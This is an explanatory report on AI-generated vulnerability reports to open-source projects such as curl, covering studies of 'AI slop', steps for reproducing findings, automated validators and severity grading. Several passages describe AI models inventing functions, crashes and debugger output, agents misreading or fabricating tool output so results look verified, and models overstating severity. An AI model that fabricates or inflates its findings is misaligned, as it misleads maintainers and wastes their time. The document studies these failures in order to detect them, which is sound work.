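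These figures are estimates by the people involved, and they group good AI-written changes with bad human ones. They also cover pull requests (proposed code changes), not vulnerability reports. Curl has had little trouble with pull requests because about 200 automated jobs test each one before a person needs to look at it. Vulnerability reports written in prose have no such filter, so someone must read each one.

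Afroz and colleagues also studied mainly pull requests. They collected more than two million pull requests and issues (public bug reports and requests) from 294 popular projects, fitted a model to the data from 2023 and 2024, and compared its forecast for 2025 with what happened. There were 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, and the share that maintainers accepted was 1% below the forecast. For people who contributed only once, the accepted share was 18% below the forecast.

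Afroz and colleagues call this a structural crisis, but the extra 520 pull requests a week come to fewer than two per project. One-time contributors sent about 25 of them, across all 294 projects. The study also has no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 2025 could have contributed to the increase. The number of issues fell, contrary to the researchers' expectations. When they tested January 2024 as a false start date for the change, their method found an effect on issues then too, so its results on issues are unreliable.

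Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts, collected in September 2025, to study how developers talk about the problem. The most common theme was the incentives behind slop, such as bounties and public contribution counts that reward quantity. They compare this to overgrazing on common land, because the person who sends a report gains from it while the whole project has to check it. But the researchers searched for the phrase "AI slop", which finds people who are already annoyed, and they say that their counts do not show how common these views are.

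Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring the problem, though they studied bug reports of every kind. They examined 120,918 reports to 101 projects from January 2024 to September 2026. Two language models labeled the reports, and people settled disagreements. The share that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These figures are minimums, since the researchers could count only reports in which someone mentioned or suspected AI. Among AI-involved reports on which maintainers gave a clear verdict, the share judged valid rose by about five percentage points a quarter, which fits curl's experience.

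However, many reports got no clear verdict. For AI-involved reports, the undecided share grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. It was 62% for bugs AI discovered, and maintainers replied to fewer than a fifth of those within 30 days. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers see little reason to investigate a problem that no user has run into. Stenberg similarly complains that many of the flaws models find in curl depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

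### Why curl and Google disagree

Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, while Google paused its bounty in October because of invalid reports. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as invalid. The curl team confirmed 15–16% of the reports it received in the spring as vulnerabilities, so it could also have said that the vast majority were invalid. Stenberg doesn't call the rest slop, because many describe a real bug. Google's rules cover flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data, so Google could reject an accurate report of a harmless bug, or of a crash that exposes nothing.

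Money probably explains much of the rest, since Google was still paying and curl was not. Someone who thinks a report has even a 1% chance of earning $500 can expect to make $5 on average from sending it, and a model writes it in a minute. But money isn't the whole explanation. At Stenberg's February talk, a member of the audience said security reports to their project had risen by 600%, although the project had never offered a bounty. Stenberg also thinks many people who send bad reports believe they are helping.

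The two projects probably also attract different reporters. Without a reward, the people most likely to report flaws to curl are those who want the credit, are testing a tool or use curl themselves, and they have reason to care whether the finding is right. A famous company with a list of rewards also attracts beginners. This is a guess, because nobody has published data on who the reporters are.

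The kind of code may matter, but it is hard to say in which direction. Curl is a single C program, and a reporter can often prove a memory error by making it crash. Google's bounty covers many projects, and a flaw in a web framework may be dangerous only in certain applications, which makes it harder to prove. But Cloudflare saw more false positives in languages like C, so curl should have received more of them.

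### Arguments about the remedies

Closing a bounty removes a motive to invent flaws, but it also ends the pay for good work. By the autumn of 2024 curl had made 69 payments to 27 people, and the top five had earned 44 of them. One researcher, Harry Sintonen, had received $29,620 for 25 reports. Stenberg expected the best researchers to keep reporting flaws without pay, and curl has not run short of findings since. A less famous project might run short, because finding a flaw there does less for a researcher's reputation.

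Google still pays for flaws in its Chrome browser but has cut some rewards to a tenth of what they were. A complete attack on the browser still earns up to $250,000, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, and Google expects its total payouts in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025. Large rewards for complete attacks make sense because a working attack is hard to fake, which makes a strong finding easy to recognise. Nextcloud's demand for screenshots gives much weaker protection. Some of the maintainers whose accounts Afroz and colleagues collected had received AI-made screenshots of an interface that did not exist.

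People who object to AI often tell Stenberg to ignore reports made with AI as slop. He replies that most of these reports are now correct, and that a flaw is just as dangerous when a model finds it. Curl also has a reputation to protect, and some of its developers sell support contracts that require them to deliver secure releases.

The July pause is consistent with this. The team ignored everything for a month, and nothing bad is known to have happened, but it had only postponed the reports and went back to work on them in August. Stenberg also agrees that some true reports deserve little attention, and he now wants to turn down more reports of flaws that harm no real user. But someone has to assess a report before the team can know that it is harmless, and the assessment is most of the work. Partly for this reason, curl has handled the less serious reports in public since late October,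 so that others can help.

More staff would help projects handle true reports, but few projects are getting any. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to pay for developers, and he promised to keep supporting paying customers through the July pause, but no new customers signed up. When Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which of eleven remedies they would adopt, 73% chose stricter automated tests and 34% chose recruiting more people for triage, the lowest share for any remedy.

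Maintainers use AI too. Three-quarters of those in the Linux Foundation's survey use it to help vet contributions. At curl, AI scanners led to 200 to 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. A project that scans its own code can fix a flaw before several people report it separately.

Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of bugs they had found through AI-assisted fuzzing. They reran every reproducer on the latest version, had colleagues check for misuse of the software, and promised to answer questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the reports and rejected two. The other 14 had not received a clear verdict when the researchers published their results.

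## Checking that the flaw exists

Whoever ran the model has to test each candidate finding before a maintainer sees it. The test has five steps, ordered from least to most effort, so nobody sets up a virtual machine for a finding that fails a text search.

### Five steps

The checker, usually the person who ran the model, starts by looking up every name in the candidate finding: the file, the function and the version. The search should include the program's libraries, since the function may belong to one of them. An empty result means the model invented the name or the code has changed since the version the model read. A finding that names nothing specific is suspect too. Among the bug reports that Liu and colleagues studied, the odds of a maintainer confirming a report were about a third lower when it left out the affected component, the largest drop for any missing detail.

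The checker then reads the code path from the point where outside data enters the program to the line where the fault supposedly happens. This catches claims that depend on something impossible, such as a bad value reaching that line when an earlier function has already rejected it.

In January 2026 someone sent ten findings to Browser-use, an open-source tool that lets AI models operate a web browser. A product called Argus Security had produced them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One described an attack that would work only if an outsider could control a web address in the code. A member of the project replied that the address was a fixed value pointing to GitHub, which anyone could have seen by looking at where the program sets it.

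Reading the code can also confirm a flaw. Claude had spotted that a check for missing encryption keys in OpenSSL's code for RISC-V processors was the wrong way round, and a reporter told the developers in March 2026. The reporter, who was no RISC-V expert, explained in a few lines how the code differed from the comment beside it. The maintainer apologised and promised a fix and a test.

A check on the path doesn't always work, though. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include SAST*, a post about static analysis, gives an example from Express, a web framework. Applications compared redirect addresses with a list of allowed sites, but malformed addresses could get past the comparison because of how the software encoded and then interpreted them. Whoever reads the code therefore has to ask whether a check still holds after all later processing of the data.

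The third step is to download a fresh copy of the current source, build it without changes and write down the exact version. A model that searches code may also edit it, for instance to print diagnostic output, so its copy may differ from the program people use. If the model introduced the flaw itself, or the developers have since fixed it, the reproducer works in the model's copy and fails in the new one.

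The program is worth building twice, once as users get it and once with a checking tool such as AddressSanitizer. An error that only the tool notices can still be real, but maintainers may not care about it. Maintainers rejected two reports from Liu and colleagues, one of which concerned failures that appeared only with such tools switched on. The report should say which build shows the fault.

The checker can now run the reproducer in a virtual machine or container with no access to anything valuable. Isolation protects the checker from code that a model wrote. It also leaves out the files, settings and leftover processes of the machine where the model worked, so a fault that depended on them will not appear.

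If the program fails, the checker compares where it failed with the location the model named. The two often differed in the SEC-bench Pro tests. The checker should also run the same test with a harmless input, because a program that fails on that too has some other problem, often in the set-up.

Some faults depend on timing and appear in only some runs. If a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in one run out of 20, a checker has a 36% chance of missing it in 20 runs and needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A report on such a fault should give the number of runs and the number of failures.

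Finally, a second person repeats the test using only the written instructions. This catches steps that the first person forgot to write down, such as installing a library months earlier. If the second person has to ask a question or gets a different result, the instructions may be missing a step.

Machine-written instructions can also be incomplete or wrong. Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built AXE, a system that tries to prove reported flaws in web applications and then writes instructions for repeating the proof. When they followed its instructions for twelve flaws in a fresh environment, eleven sets worked. For the twelfth, AXE had run the right commands but written down steps that didn't match them, an error that the record of the successful run would not have revealed.

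### Two reports to curl

Two reports that curl received sixteen months apart show the purpose of the steps. Both described a memory error that a hostile server could exploit in curl, and both included a test set-up.

| | May 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed flaw | Memory corruption in HTTP/3 transfers | Use-after-free in HTTP/2 uploads |
| Test set-up | Changes to a server program, a server script and a launch script | A complete container |
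| Evidence of the fault | Debugger commands, a crash and register contents | A fault that the curl team could trigger itself |
| Severity | High, according to the reporter | High, according to the curl team |
| Result | The team closed it as not applicable | The team confirmed it within hours |

Someone using the name evilginx reported the first flaw in May 2025. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) described a "novel exploit" against curl 8.13.0 and explained how to set up the server, launch the attack and open the crashed program in a debugger. It named the function where the program would stop and cited the contents of one register, a small storage slot in the processor, as a sign that data from the server had overwritten memory. It also included a rule for detecting the attack on a network and advice on hardening other programs.

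In his October slides, Stenberg says that nothing in the report was real. The function didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the debugger session and register contents were made up. He had found the report credible at first. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg told his audience in February that he had been a little inexperienced and had wasted far too much time on it.

Searching for the function's name would have shown immediately whether the function exists. The search would have had to cover both curl and ngtcp2, a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3, because the name begins with "ngtcp2".

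The text contains other hints. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", so it is a prediction, not a saved log. The code identifying the version of the changed server file is 1a2b3c4, which looks more like a placeholder than a real one. The author line is empty. These hints are useful but unreliable, since a newer model would probably leave fewer of them. Checking whether the function exists would still work, because a function that doesn't exist can't crash, however well the report is written.

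The second report led curl to bring a release forward, and the flaw became CVE-2026-92392. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's scanning service. Stenberg, writing on the same blog as *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recommends both the report and its container, which he calls "awesome". A container packs a program together with the exact versions of the libraries and other files it needs. That mattered here because memory layout, which decides whether an attack gets further than a crash, differs between Linux distributions, C library versions and even sets of security certificates. With only a written description, the curl team might have tested on a slightly different system, seen nothing worse than a crash and graded the flaw lower.

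The team confirmed the flaw within hours and released curl 8.23.0 early, on 14 October, with fixes for it and 21 less serious flaws. The container showed that the worst outcome was possible on one system. Stenberg would expect a crash on other systems, which is one reason the team didn't rate the flaw critical.

### What a reproducer does not prove

A reproducer can fail as described without showing a flaw in the program, most simply because it never runs the program's code. In *("possible") UAF*, 7mkrooal (2025) named a function in curl that might use freed memory and asked the team to reproduce the fault with "simplified code". A crash in that code would only show a mistake in the simplified code. Another reporter claimed that curl mishandled oversized cookies, then withdrew the claim after admitting that the attached test never ran any of curl's code.

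A test may also run real code that no outsider can reach. One report on Stenberg's public list of slop is about a buffer overflow in a small server that curl's developers use for their own tests and curl's users never run. More often, especially with fuzzing, a test calls an internal function directly with values that the rest of the program would never pass to it. Before submitting their 53 reports, Liu et al. had colleagues check for this by comparing each test with the documented rules for the functions it called, the order of the calls, and which part of the program was responsible for freeing memory. A good reproducer starts where an attacker would, with a file, a network connection or a documented function.

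Some reproducers modify the program before testing it. *HTTP/3 Protocol Smuggling and Header Injection via CRLF in QPACK value conversion* (0x0000nosfu, December 2025) claimed that a server could insert extra headers into what curl reports about a transfer. Its instructions were to add a few lines to curl's source code that made curl itself insert the extra header, then rebuild curl and connect it to any ordinary server. The header would appear, but the test doesn't show whether curl would accept such a header from a real server, which was the claim. Running the test on a build of the unmodified source produces no extra header.

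A script can also print a message such as "vulnerable" whatever the program does, much as the evilginx report supplied the crash that the reader was supposed to see. Running the script against a version of the program without the flaw exposes this, because the script still prints the message.

The hardest case is a test that runs the right code but shows correct behaviour. The 45 findings in Anthropic's November batch to curl came with reproducers, and in one of them the model had mistaken the safe behaviour for the flaw. Running the program can't settle whether the behaviour is a flaw, because it only shows what the program does. The checker has to find out what the program should do from its documentation or the standard it implements.

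A missing reproducer is weak evidence that a flaw doesn't exist. The OpenSSL developers accepted the reversed key check based on a short explanation, but that was a logic error in three lines of code, which is easier to see than most findings. In his guide for reporters, Stenberg points out that the project needs a test anyway to check its fix, so a reporter who leaves it out passes that work on to the maintainers.

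### Letting software do the checking

People can't repeat all of this for thousands of candidate findings, so companies automate as much as they can. The central tool is what Ben Asher and colleagues call a task verifier, a trusted tool that checks whether an AI agent's output has achieved the goal. For a memory error, the verifier can be a program that runs the model's input and checks for an illegal access. The agent gets the result immediately and keeps trying until it succeeds or gives up. Task verifiers helped Anthropic find the Firefox flaws, and the test cases for those flaws let Mozilla confirm them quickly.

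A verifier for a fix has to check that the original input no longer triggers the fault and that the rest of the program still works. Anthropic's researchers built tools for both checks, but they don't promise that a patch that passes them is good enough to merge.

According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, the tool validates a possible vulnerability by trying to reproduce it in an isolated environment before showing it to the user. OpenAI's developer documentation describes the steps in more detail. The model first ranks the likely issues, then tries to reproduce each one in a clean container, and the ones that reproduce get the label "validated".

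However, the model can't always reproduce a flaw. OpenAI's *Security Validation*, the model's instructions for this stage, recommends a test run but allows the model to trace the code instead when a required service is missing or the set-up would take too much effort. Users should check the evidence behind each finding, because an assessment based on code tracing rests only on the model's reading of the code.

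OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *Codex Security now in research preview*, that false-positive rates fell by more than half during the trial period. It doesn't give the starting rate or say who judged the findings, so the rate could have fallen from 80% to below 40% or from 10% to below 5%. In 30 days the system reported 11,353 findings of high or critical severity in 1.2 million commits, but OpenAI doesn't say how many it had reproduced.

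AXE is the most openly documented of these systems. It takes a suspected type of flaw, a location in the source code and a running copy of the application. One agent plans the attack, another reads the source code and a third sends requests to the application. Separate tests then check whether the attack had an effect, such as a changed database or a new account with administrator rights, so AXE can confirm logic errors that never cause a crash.

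Sajadi and colleagues tested AXE on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. It confirmed 10 in a single attempt and 12 (30%) when given five attempts. Without the source code and the hint about where to look, it confirmed four. AXE used GPT-4o, which is now very old. Given the rise in CyberGym scores, a current model would surely do better.

All 40 vulnerabilities were real, so each of the 28 failures was a real flaw missed. The researchers examined 25 of these failures, each of which could have several causes. In 15, the agents misunderstood what the flaw allowed an attacker to do. In 11, they attacked the wrong part of the application, and in 11 they skipped a step that the attack needed first, such as logging in. In two of the runs, the agents declared that the flaw wasn't exploitable. In another case, they sent malformed requests, got no useful answer and took that as a sign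 that the application had defences.

Sajadi and colleagues therefore say that a failed attempt doesn't disprove a report. How much it should lower one's confidence depends on how many real flaws the validator normally confirms. If *p* is the share of reports that are real, *c* is the share of real flaws that the validator confirms, and it never confirms a false one, then

share of unconfirmed reports that are real = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

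Suppose half the reports are real. AXE confirms 30% of real flaws, so a report it fails to confirm still has a 41% chance of being real, and deleting the unconfirmed reports would throw away many real flaws. With a validator that confirms 88% of real flaws, like the best system on CyberGym, the chance would be 11%, and a busy team might reasonably review the unconfirmed reports last.

The formula assumes that the validator never confirms a false report. The researchers claim perfect precision for AXE, but their 40 cases can't test this because they include no false reports. A test on Letta, a platform for AI agents, provides a little evidence. The static analysis tool Semgrep raised 122 warnings about Letta's code, and the researchers gave AXE the nine that concerned running code on the fly. AXE built working attacks from four of them. Three exploited the same known vulnerability, and the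 fourth exploited an unpublished flaw that the developers had already removed from the newest version. The researchers read the code behind the other five warnings and found no way for an outsider to reach it. AXE was apparently right about all nine, which is encouraging, but nine cases are far too few to rule out an error rate of, say, 10%.

### When a model's check is independent

Several AI agents had reviewed the findings in the Browser-use report and removed 23.1% of them, which means they discarded three of 13 and kept ten. The report called its attack scenario "validated", but the agents had evidently judged one another's arguments, and none of them had established that an outsider could change the address.

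A model's check of its own finding is independent if the model can't influence the verdict. The model may write the input, but something else, such as a crash recorded by AddressSanitizer or a test of the application's database, must show whether the input worked. The program under test must also be a fresh build that the model can't edit. AXE meets both conditions because its agents run in a separate container from the application and can reach it only over the network.

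The model also shouldn't be the one to report the results. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, describe agents that run a compiler or an analysis tool and then misread or invent its output, so that the result looks verified. They say researchers have hardly studied this in security work, so nobody knows how often it happens. The software that runs the agent can easily save the raw output and show it to the checker next to the model's summary.

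A second copy of the model can help discard weak findings by reading the first copy's report, but its review isn't independent. Both copies learned from the same data and tend to reach the same conclusions, and the second starts from the first's argument. A different model that sees only the claim and the source code would be better. With either reviewer, the finding still has to be tested by running the code, and a person still has to read the code path, because an automatic test will also confirm behaviour that is correct.

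### What 120,918 bug reports show

Liu and colleagues have the only large dataset on whether reproducing a bug is associated with a better report. They randomly selected 100 popular GitHub projects in eight programming languages and added the Linux kernel. One model, GLM 5.3, checked each report and the discussion below it for explicit signs of AI use. It sorted the reports into those where AI had found the bug (396), those where AI had helped with a bug that a person had run into (2,508), and those where a maintainer only suspected AI use (96). It also recorded which tasks AI had helped with. A second model, from another company, repeated the work. People reviewed only the disagreements, so an error that both models made could go unnoticed.

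The researchers counted a report as valid if a maintainer confirmed the bug, invalid if a maintainer rejected it, and uncertain otherwise. They left the uncertain reports out of the main comparison, which covered 68,773 reports, mostly of ordinary bugs.

Among reports that received a verdict, maintainers confirmed 81% of those in which AI had helped to reproduce the bug or test for it, compared with 61% of all reports involving AI and 51% of reports that didn't involve AI. The researchers adjusted for the project, the quarter, how the bug was found and how complete the report was, because some projects confirm more reports than others and confirmation rates change over time. After these adjustments, AI-assisted reproduction was associated with 2.25 times the odds of confirmation.

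The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a report with a 60% chance of confirmation, 2.25 times the odds means a 77% chance. The estimate is imprecise because only about 265 reports had this kind of help, and some of those never got a verdict. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.16 to 4.38 times the odds, which means a chance of 64% to 87% in the same example. Using AI to diagnose the problem was associated with 1.42 times the odds of confirmation. Using it to write the report made no detectable difference.

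The association between reproduction and valid reports has at least three possible explanations other than reproduction making reports better. People can reproduce real bugs and mostly can't reproduce imaginary ones, so a report may include a reproduction because the bug is real. Reporters who test are probably more careful in other ways. And a maintainer with a working test can confirm a bug in minutes, while the same bug without one may stay uncertain and be left out of the calculation. A trial that randomly assigned reporters to attach or omit a test could separate these explanations, but it would waste maintainers' time.

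If real bugs reproduce and imaginary ones don't, trying to reproduce each candidate finding is a sound way to sort them, whatever effect a test has on the report's reader. But attaching a test that nobody has run doesn't make a false finding true. Maintainers rejected eight (24%) of the 34 reproducers that people openly described as AI-made, compared with 5% of the other reproducers.

A report of a confirmed bug can still contain errors. Maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes in all the reports they judged valid, whether or not those reports involved AI. Liu and colleagues advise reporters to mark any explanation they haven't tested as a hypothesis and keep it separate from what they saw the program do.

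## Checking that it is a security problem, and how serious

A fault can appear on every machine that runs a program and still harm nobody, as was true of most of the scanner's November findings in curl. After reproducing a finding, the checker still has to ask what an attacker could do with it.

### From a fault to a threat

The checker should first work out whether an attacker can reach the faulty code in a set-up that people use, by listing everything the fault requires: settings, build options, other installed software, and anything the user has to do. If the fault appears with default settings, the checker doesn't need to argue this point further. A fault that requires an unusual setting can still count if the setting is plausible, such as a login method that only large companies use. Stenberg discounts odd results that occur on every use, because an application's developer would notice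 them immediately.

When a model has only read the code, the checker has to look for a way to reach the suspect line. Suppose the model finds that a function would crash if it received a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. Liu and colleagues advise checking whether any supported call to the program can pass a null pointer to that function. If none can, the crash is only theoretical.

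The next check is whether the documentation already describes the problem. Three of the five supposed vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found in curl in May were shortcomings that curl's documentation for programmers already described. Stenberg tells people who report bugs that a documented problem probably isn't a vulnerability, and says people often report odd behaviour that the manual had clearly warned them about. For instance, a library may require the calling program to keep a block of memory until a transfer ends. A program that frees the memory early will crash, but the mistake is in that program. If many programs contain the same mistake, the library's maintainers may want to change the function, and an ordinary public bug report is the place to suggest it.

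Then the checker compares the finding with the project's threat model. The Linux kernel has a detailed one, but many projects have none. Programmes on the reporting site HackerOne share a list of findings they don't accept by default, called *Standard Ineligible Findings*. In it, HackerOne asks reporters to consider realistic attack scenarios and the security impact of their findings. A company that wants reports of something on the list has to say so on its own page. If a project has published neither a threat model nor a list, its past decisions are the best guide.

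Finally, the checker compares what an attacker can do before and after using the flaw. A flaw that lets an administrator run commands on a server usually gives them no new power, because administrators can do that anyway. The same flaw is critical if any visitor can use it. It also matters on a hosting service where each customer administers only one site, because a customer could use it to reach other customers' sites.

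### Why maintainers reject reports

Liu and colleagues studied 120,918 bug reports, and their results show how often people skip these checks. They sorted maintainers' reasons for rejecting reports into six groups, and one report could fall into several. Maintainers had rejected about 600 reports that involved AI. In 25% of these, the software was behaving as its developers intended. In 23%, the problem was out of scope because it belonged to another project, affected an unsupported version, or occurred only in a development or test environment. Running a reproducer would not have caught most of the reports in these two groups, because the behaviour they describe really happens.

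The remaining reasons for rejection were misuse of the software, faults that nobody could reproduce, wrong technical claims, and a mixed group that included duplicates. Wrong claims were 4.6 percentage points more common in rejected reports that involved AI than in other rejected reports. The gap was 14 points when AI had found the bug. These are mostly ordinary bug reports, so the shares for security reports alone may differ.

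Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public security reports from HackerOne. The recipients had not accepted 1,400 of them, or 14%, which is an unusually low rejection rate. Of the reports the curl team had received by the autumn of 2024, 85% were not confirmed as vulnerabilities. Public reports are probably better than average, since neither side has much reason to publish a bad one.

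To see why recipients turned reports down, the researchers studied the most common type, information disclosure, in which software reveals something it shouldn't. They drew up 15 categories of rejection, 12 of which cover reports that HackerOne labels "informative", meaning they contain useful information but require no security action. Typical examples are an already public version number, a password used only for testing, a flaw in somebody else's software, and a real finding whose impact is too small to act on. The researchers do not report how many rejections fell into each category.

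The researchers also asked GPT-5 to judge the reports. It recognised 91% of the valid ones but only 28% of those that recipients had rejected. On information disclosure reports alone, it caught 29% of the rejected ones, and this rose to 86% when the researchers showed it similar past reports and explained why recipients had rejected the bad ones. A list of the systems that each programme covers helped much less. Anyone who uses a model to filter findings should therefore give it the project's earlier decisions. Curl's maintainers often look back at how they judged recent flaws in the same way. Even with the examples, about 41% of the reports that GPT-5 rejected were valid, so a person should still check whatever it discards.

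### Three scans of curl

Three AI-assisted scans of curl in 2026 ended with the same security team as judge, which makes them unusually easy to compare.

Anthropic's November email rated one of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities medium and the other 44 low. The curl team downgraded the medium one to low and agreed with four of the others. It did not count the remaining 40 as vulnerabilities, including the one that had the problem backwards.

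| Scan | Findings sent | Judged vulnerabilities | Verdict on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 (20%), low severity | 1 plain bug, 3 documented behaviours |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 (5%) | Bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives |
| Anthropic's scanner, November | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 (11%), all low severity | 36 plain bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 backwards |

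In the November batch, 91% of the findings reported as vulnerabilities were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Anthropic's public rate of 94.2% also counts every real problem. The 11% is the fairer test of the scanner's judgement about security, because the scanner had already listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs in the same email. Most of the findings it classed as vulnerabilities belonged on that list. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg calls the reports high quality but "way too eager" to claim vulnerabilities.

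The team's higher threshold for "low severity" also brought the rate down. Some of the 36 would probably have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier, but nobody has said how many.

The Trail of Bits figure comes from *Daniel's week* (June 12, 2026), an email in which Stenberg reports on a week that one of the firm's engineers spent on curl's code. The verdict seems to have held until the next release, on 24 June. AISLE (2026), which sells a competing system and found six of the flaws fixed in that release, credits researchers using OpenAI's models with one of them and researchers using Anthropic's models with another. The 5% is not directly comparable with the other rates, since the firm's list of 22 was not a list of claimed vulnerabilities. The Mythos Preview report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, and including those brings its rate down to about 4%, nearly the same.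 (Counts that give the model four false positives in curl include the plain bug.)

After the Mythos Preview scan, Stenberg saw no gain over the earlier AI tools and wrote that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". Many people replied that curl was a poor test because it is one of the most reviewed and fuzzed programs in the world. The scan report also described flaws in curl's most heavily used code as unlikely. Stenberg answered in a later blog post, *The pressure*, that this might be true but was the result of decades of work, and that curl still had undiscovered flaws.

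He was right about the undiscovered flaws. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low, and one of the 18 had been in the code since March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). By November, when Stenberg published *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl that year. The scan in May had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but in September Anthropic's own scanner found the use-after-free that the team rated high severity.

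Other people found many more vulnerabilities within weeks of the May scan, so the thoroughness of earlier checks can't fully explain why it found only one. That supports Stenberg's scepticism about the scan. It is weaker evidence about the model, because the comparison is between one scan with an unknown budget and dozens of people searching for months. Nobody has run Mythos Preview and an older model on the same version of curl with the same amount of computing.

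### How severity grades work

The curl team grades each vulnerability by judgement. It rated its September use-after-free flaw high rather than critical. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the victim's computer, but the attacker had to match the layout of the program's memory and know what kind of processor the victim had, and the victim had to be uploading a file of roughly the right size to that server.

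CVSS, the scoring system that curl's team refuses to use, reduces a flaw to eight answers in its third version. Four describe how easy the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what account it requires, and whether a user has to do something. Three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each graded none, low or high. The eighth, called scope, records whether the attack crosses from one security authority into another, for instance out of a confined program into the system that confines it. A fixed formula turns these answers into a score. For flaws that stay within one authority,

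impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*))

ease = 8.22 × *V* × *X* × *P* × *U*

score = impact + ease, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

*C*, *I* and *A* are the values for the three kinds of harm: 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. *V*, *X*, *P* and *U* are the weights for the attacker's position, the complexity of the attack, the account required and any user involvement. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical.

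Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the network without an account or a user's help. The flaw scores 5.3 (medium) if it reveals a little data, 7.5 (high) if it reveals all the data, and 9.8 (critical) if it also gives the attacker full control. The 9.8 drops to 7.2 if the attacker first needs an administrator's account. Whoever scores a flaw can therefore change its rating by one or two grades with a single assumption about what it could lead to.

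### Why models and people overrate

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) studied how models make these assumptions. They took 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty site for open-source software. The reporter and recipient of each report had agreed on all eight answers. Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, graded the reports under several kinds of instruction. The best result was 49.6% of reports graded correctly, compared with 39% for always answering "medium".

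The models mostly erred by grading reports too high. Every combination of model and instruction overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. When the instructions included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 reports with a low grade. Feng and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a high grade needs only one believable route to serious harm, while a low grade requires confidence that no such route exists, which a report rarely provides.

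They read the models' reasoning on four reports in detail and found three kinds of mistake:

- The models treated possible harm as harm that had happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker might use it to plant login keys. The flaw revealed no data, so the agreed harm to confidentiality was none. Every model that gave a usable answer rated it high.
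- They confused the amount of damage with the crossing of a security boundary. An example in the CVSS specification concerns a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise the computer's system files, which Word already has the authority to change. The right answer is that the scope stays the same, and all eight models said that it changed.
- They filled gaps with the worst case. A model would often remark that a report was incomplete and then raise the severity.

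These models are old, and the detailed analysis is based on four reports. A small trial suggests that a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, still makes the first mistake. The report used in the trial said that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers restructured the report to separate what the test had shown from what the reporter thought might follow, the model scored the flaw 4.2.

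Anthropic's scanner graded 44 of its 45 findings in curl as low, so its usual error was to rate a flaw one step too high, as "low" instead of "no vulnerability". That step matters more than any other, because it decides whether a flaw gets a CVE and an advisory.

Human reporters have the same tendency. Stenberg says models are bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities and at judging how severe a vulnerability is, but that people always have been too. He thinks researchers almost never understate a problem. Bounties that pay more for higher grades encourage overstatement, and so does credit for a serious discovery. Models trained on such reports may have learned to overstate from them, although Feng and colleagues did not test this.

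### A bug below "low"

Some faults carry a security risk so small that curl's maintainers call them "lower than low" and assign no CVE. One reporter refused to accept this, which led to the first dispute since curl began assigning its own CVEs. Stenberg describes the dispute on the blog where he published *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

The fault was in how some builds of curl checked certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. A wildcard certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `shop.example.com`, but these builds also wrongly accepted it for `.example.com`, which has nothing before the dot. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so curl could connect to one only if somebody had added it to the computer's own list of addresses or something similar. The site at that address would also need a matching wildcard certificate. Changing a computer's address list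 normally takes administrator rights, and a person with those rights could replace curl itself.

The curl team fixed the fault on 8 December 2025, added tests and decided against a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which contacted the team in February 2026 and asked for its reasons again on 28 May and 15 June. The team sent much the same answer each time. On 24 June MITRE agreed with the team, because the attacker had to be local and already have privileges.

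On the same day, curl released a fix for another bug involving a stray dot, and this one did get a CVE. Curl is supposed to stop websites from setting cookies for a whole shared suffix such as `co.uk`, because it would then send those cookies to unrelated sites. An extra dot at the end of the address defeated this check. The two mistakes look almost alike in the code, but only the cookie bug could be exploited by a hostile website without any access to the user's computer.

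### The case against strict maintainers

The team's main argument for strictness is that each CVE creates work for everyone else. Billions of copies of curl are in use, so when a new CVE is issued, security teams around the world check their systems and install updates. That work protects nobody if the flaw can't realistically hurt anyone. The team can't dismiss every low-severity flaw, though, because a reporter can appeal and somebody else can then assign the CVE.

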